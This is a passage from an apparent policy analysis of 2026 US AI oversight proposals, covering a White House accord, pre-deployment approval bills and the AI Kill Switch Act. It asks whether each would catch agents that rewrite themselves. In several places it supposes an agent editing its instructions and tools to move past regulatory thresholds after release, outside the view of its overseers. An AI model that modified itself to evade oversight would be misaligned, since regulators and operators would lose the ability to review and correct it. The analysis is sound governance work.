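In September six technology companies signed a White House accord and promised internal controls, a team to check them, and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the commitments are voluntary and that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

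None of these arrangements is approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because companies don't have to submit to testing and the government has no formal veto. The order also ties the government's access to a model's release and doesn't require another review if the model changes afterwards. An agent could therefore be below the threshold at release and edit itself past it a month later.

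Stricter proposals could miss the same change. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that the largest AI projects need one approval before large-scale training and another before deployment. A deployed agent that rewrites its instructions would trigger neither, though the proposal also includes monitoring after deployment, which might catch the effects.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence and require government approval before companies deploy other advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune the systems the bill covers until a new federal department was ready, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The effect on a self-modifying agent would depend heavily on what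 "modify" means. If it included changes to memory, an agent could break the law by saving notes, but if it meant only changes to weights, an agent could still alter its behaviour considerably by rewriting its instructions and tools.

The AI Kill Switch Act would avoid that problem by regulating what happens after something goes wrong. The bill, which was still in committee in late November, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to tell the department about a serious incident. An agent that made ten changes a day could make 150 more in that time, so investigators would need a saved copy of the version that caused the harm.
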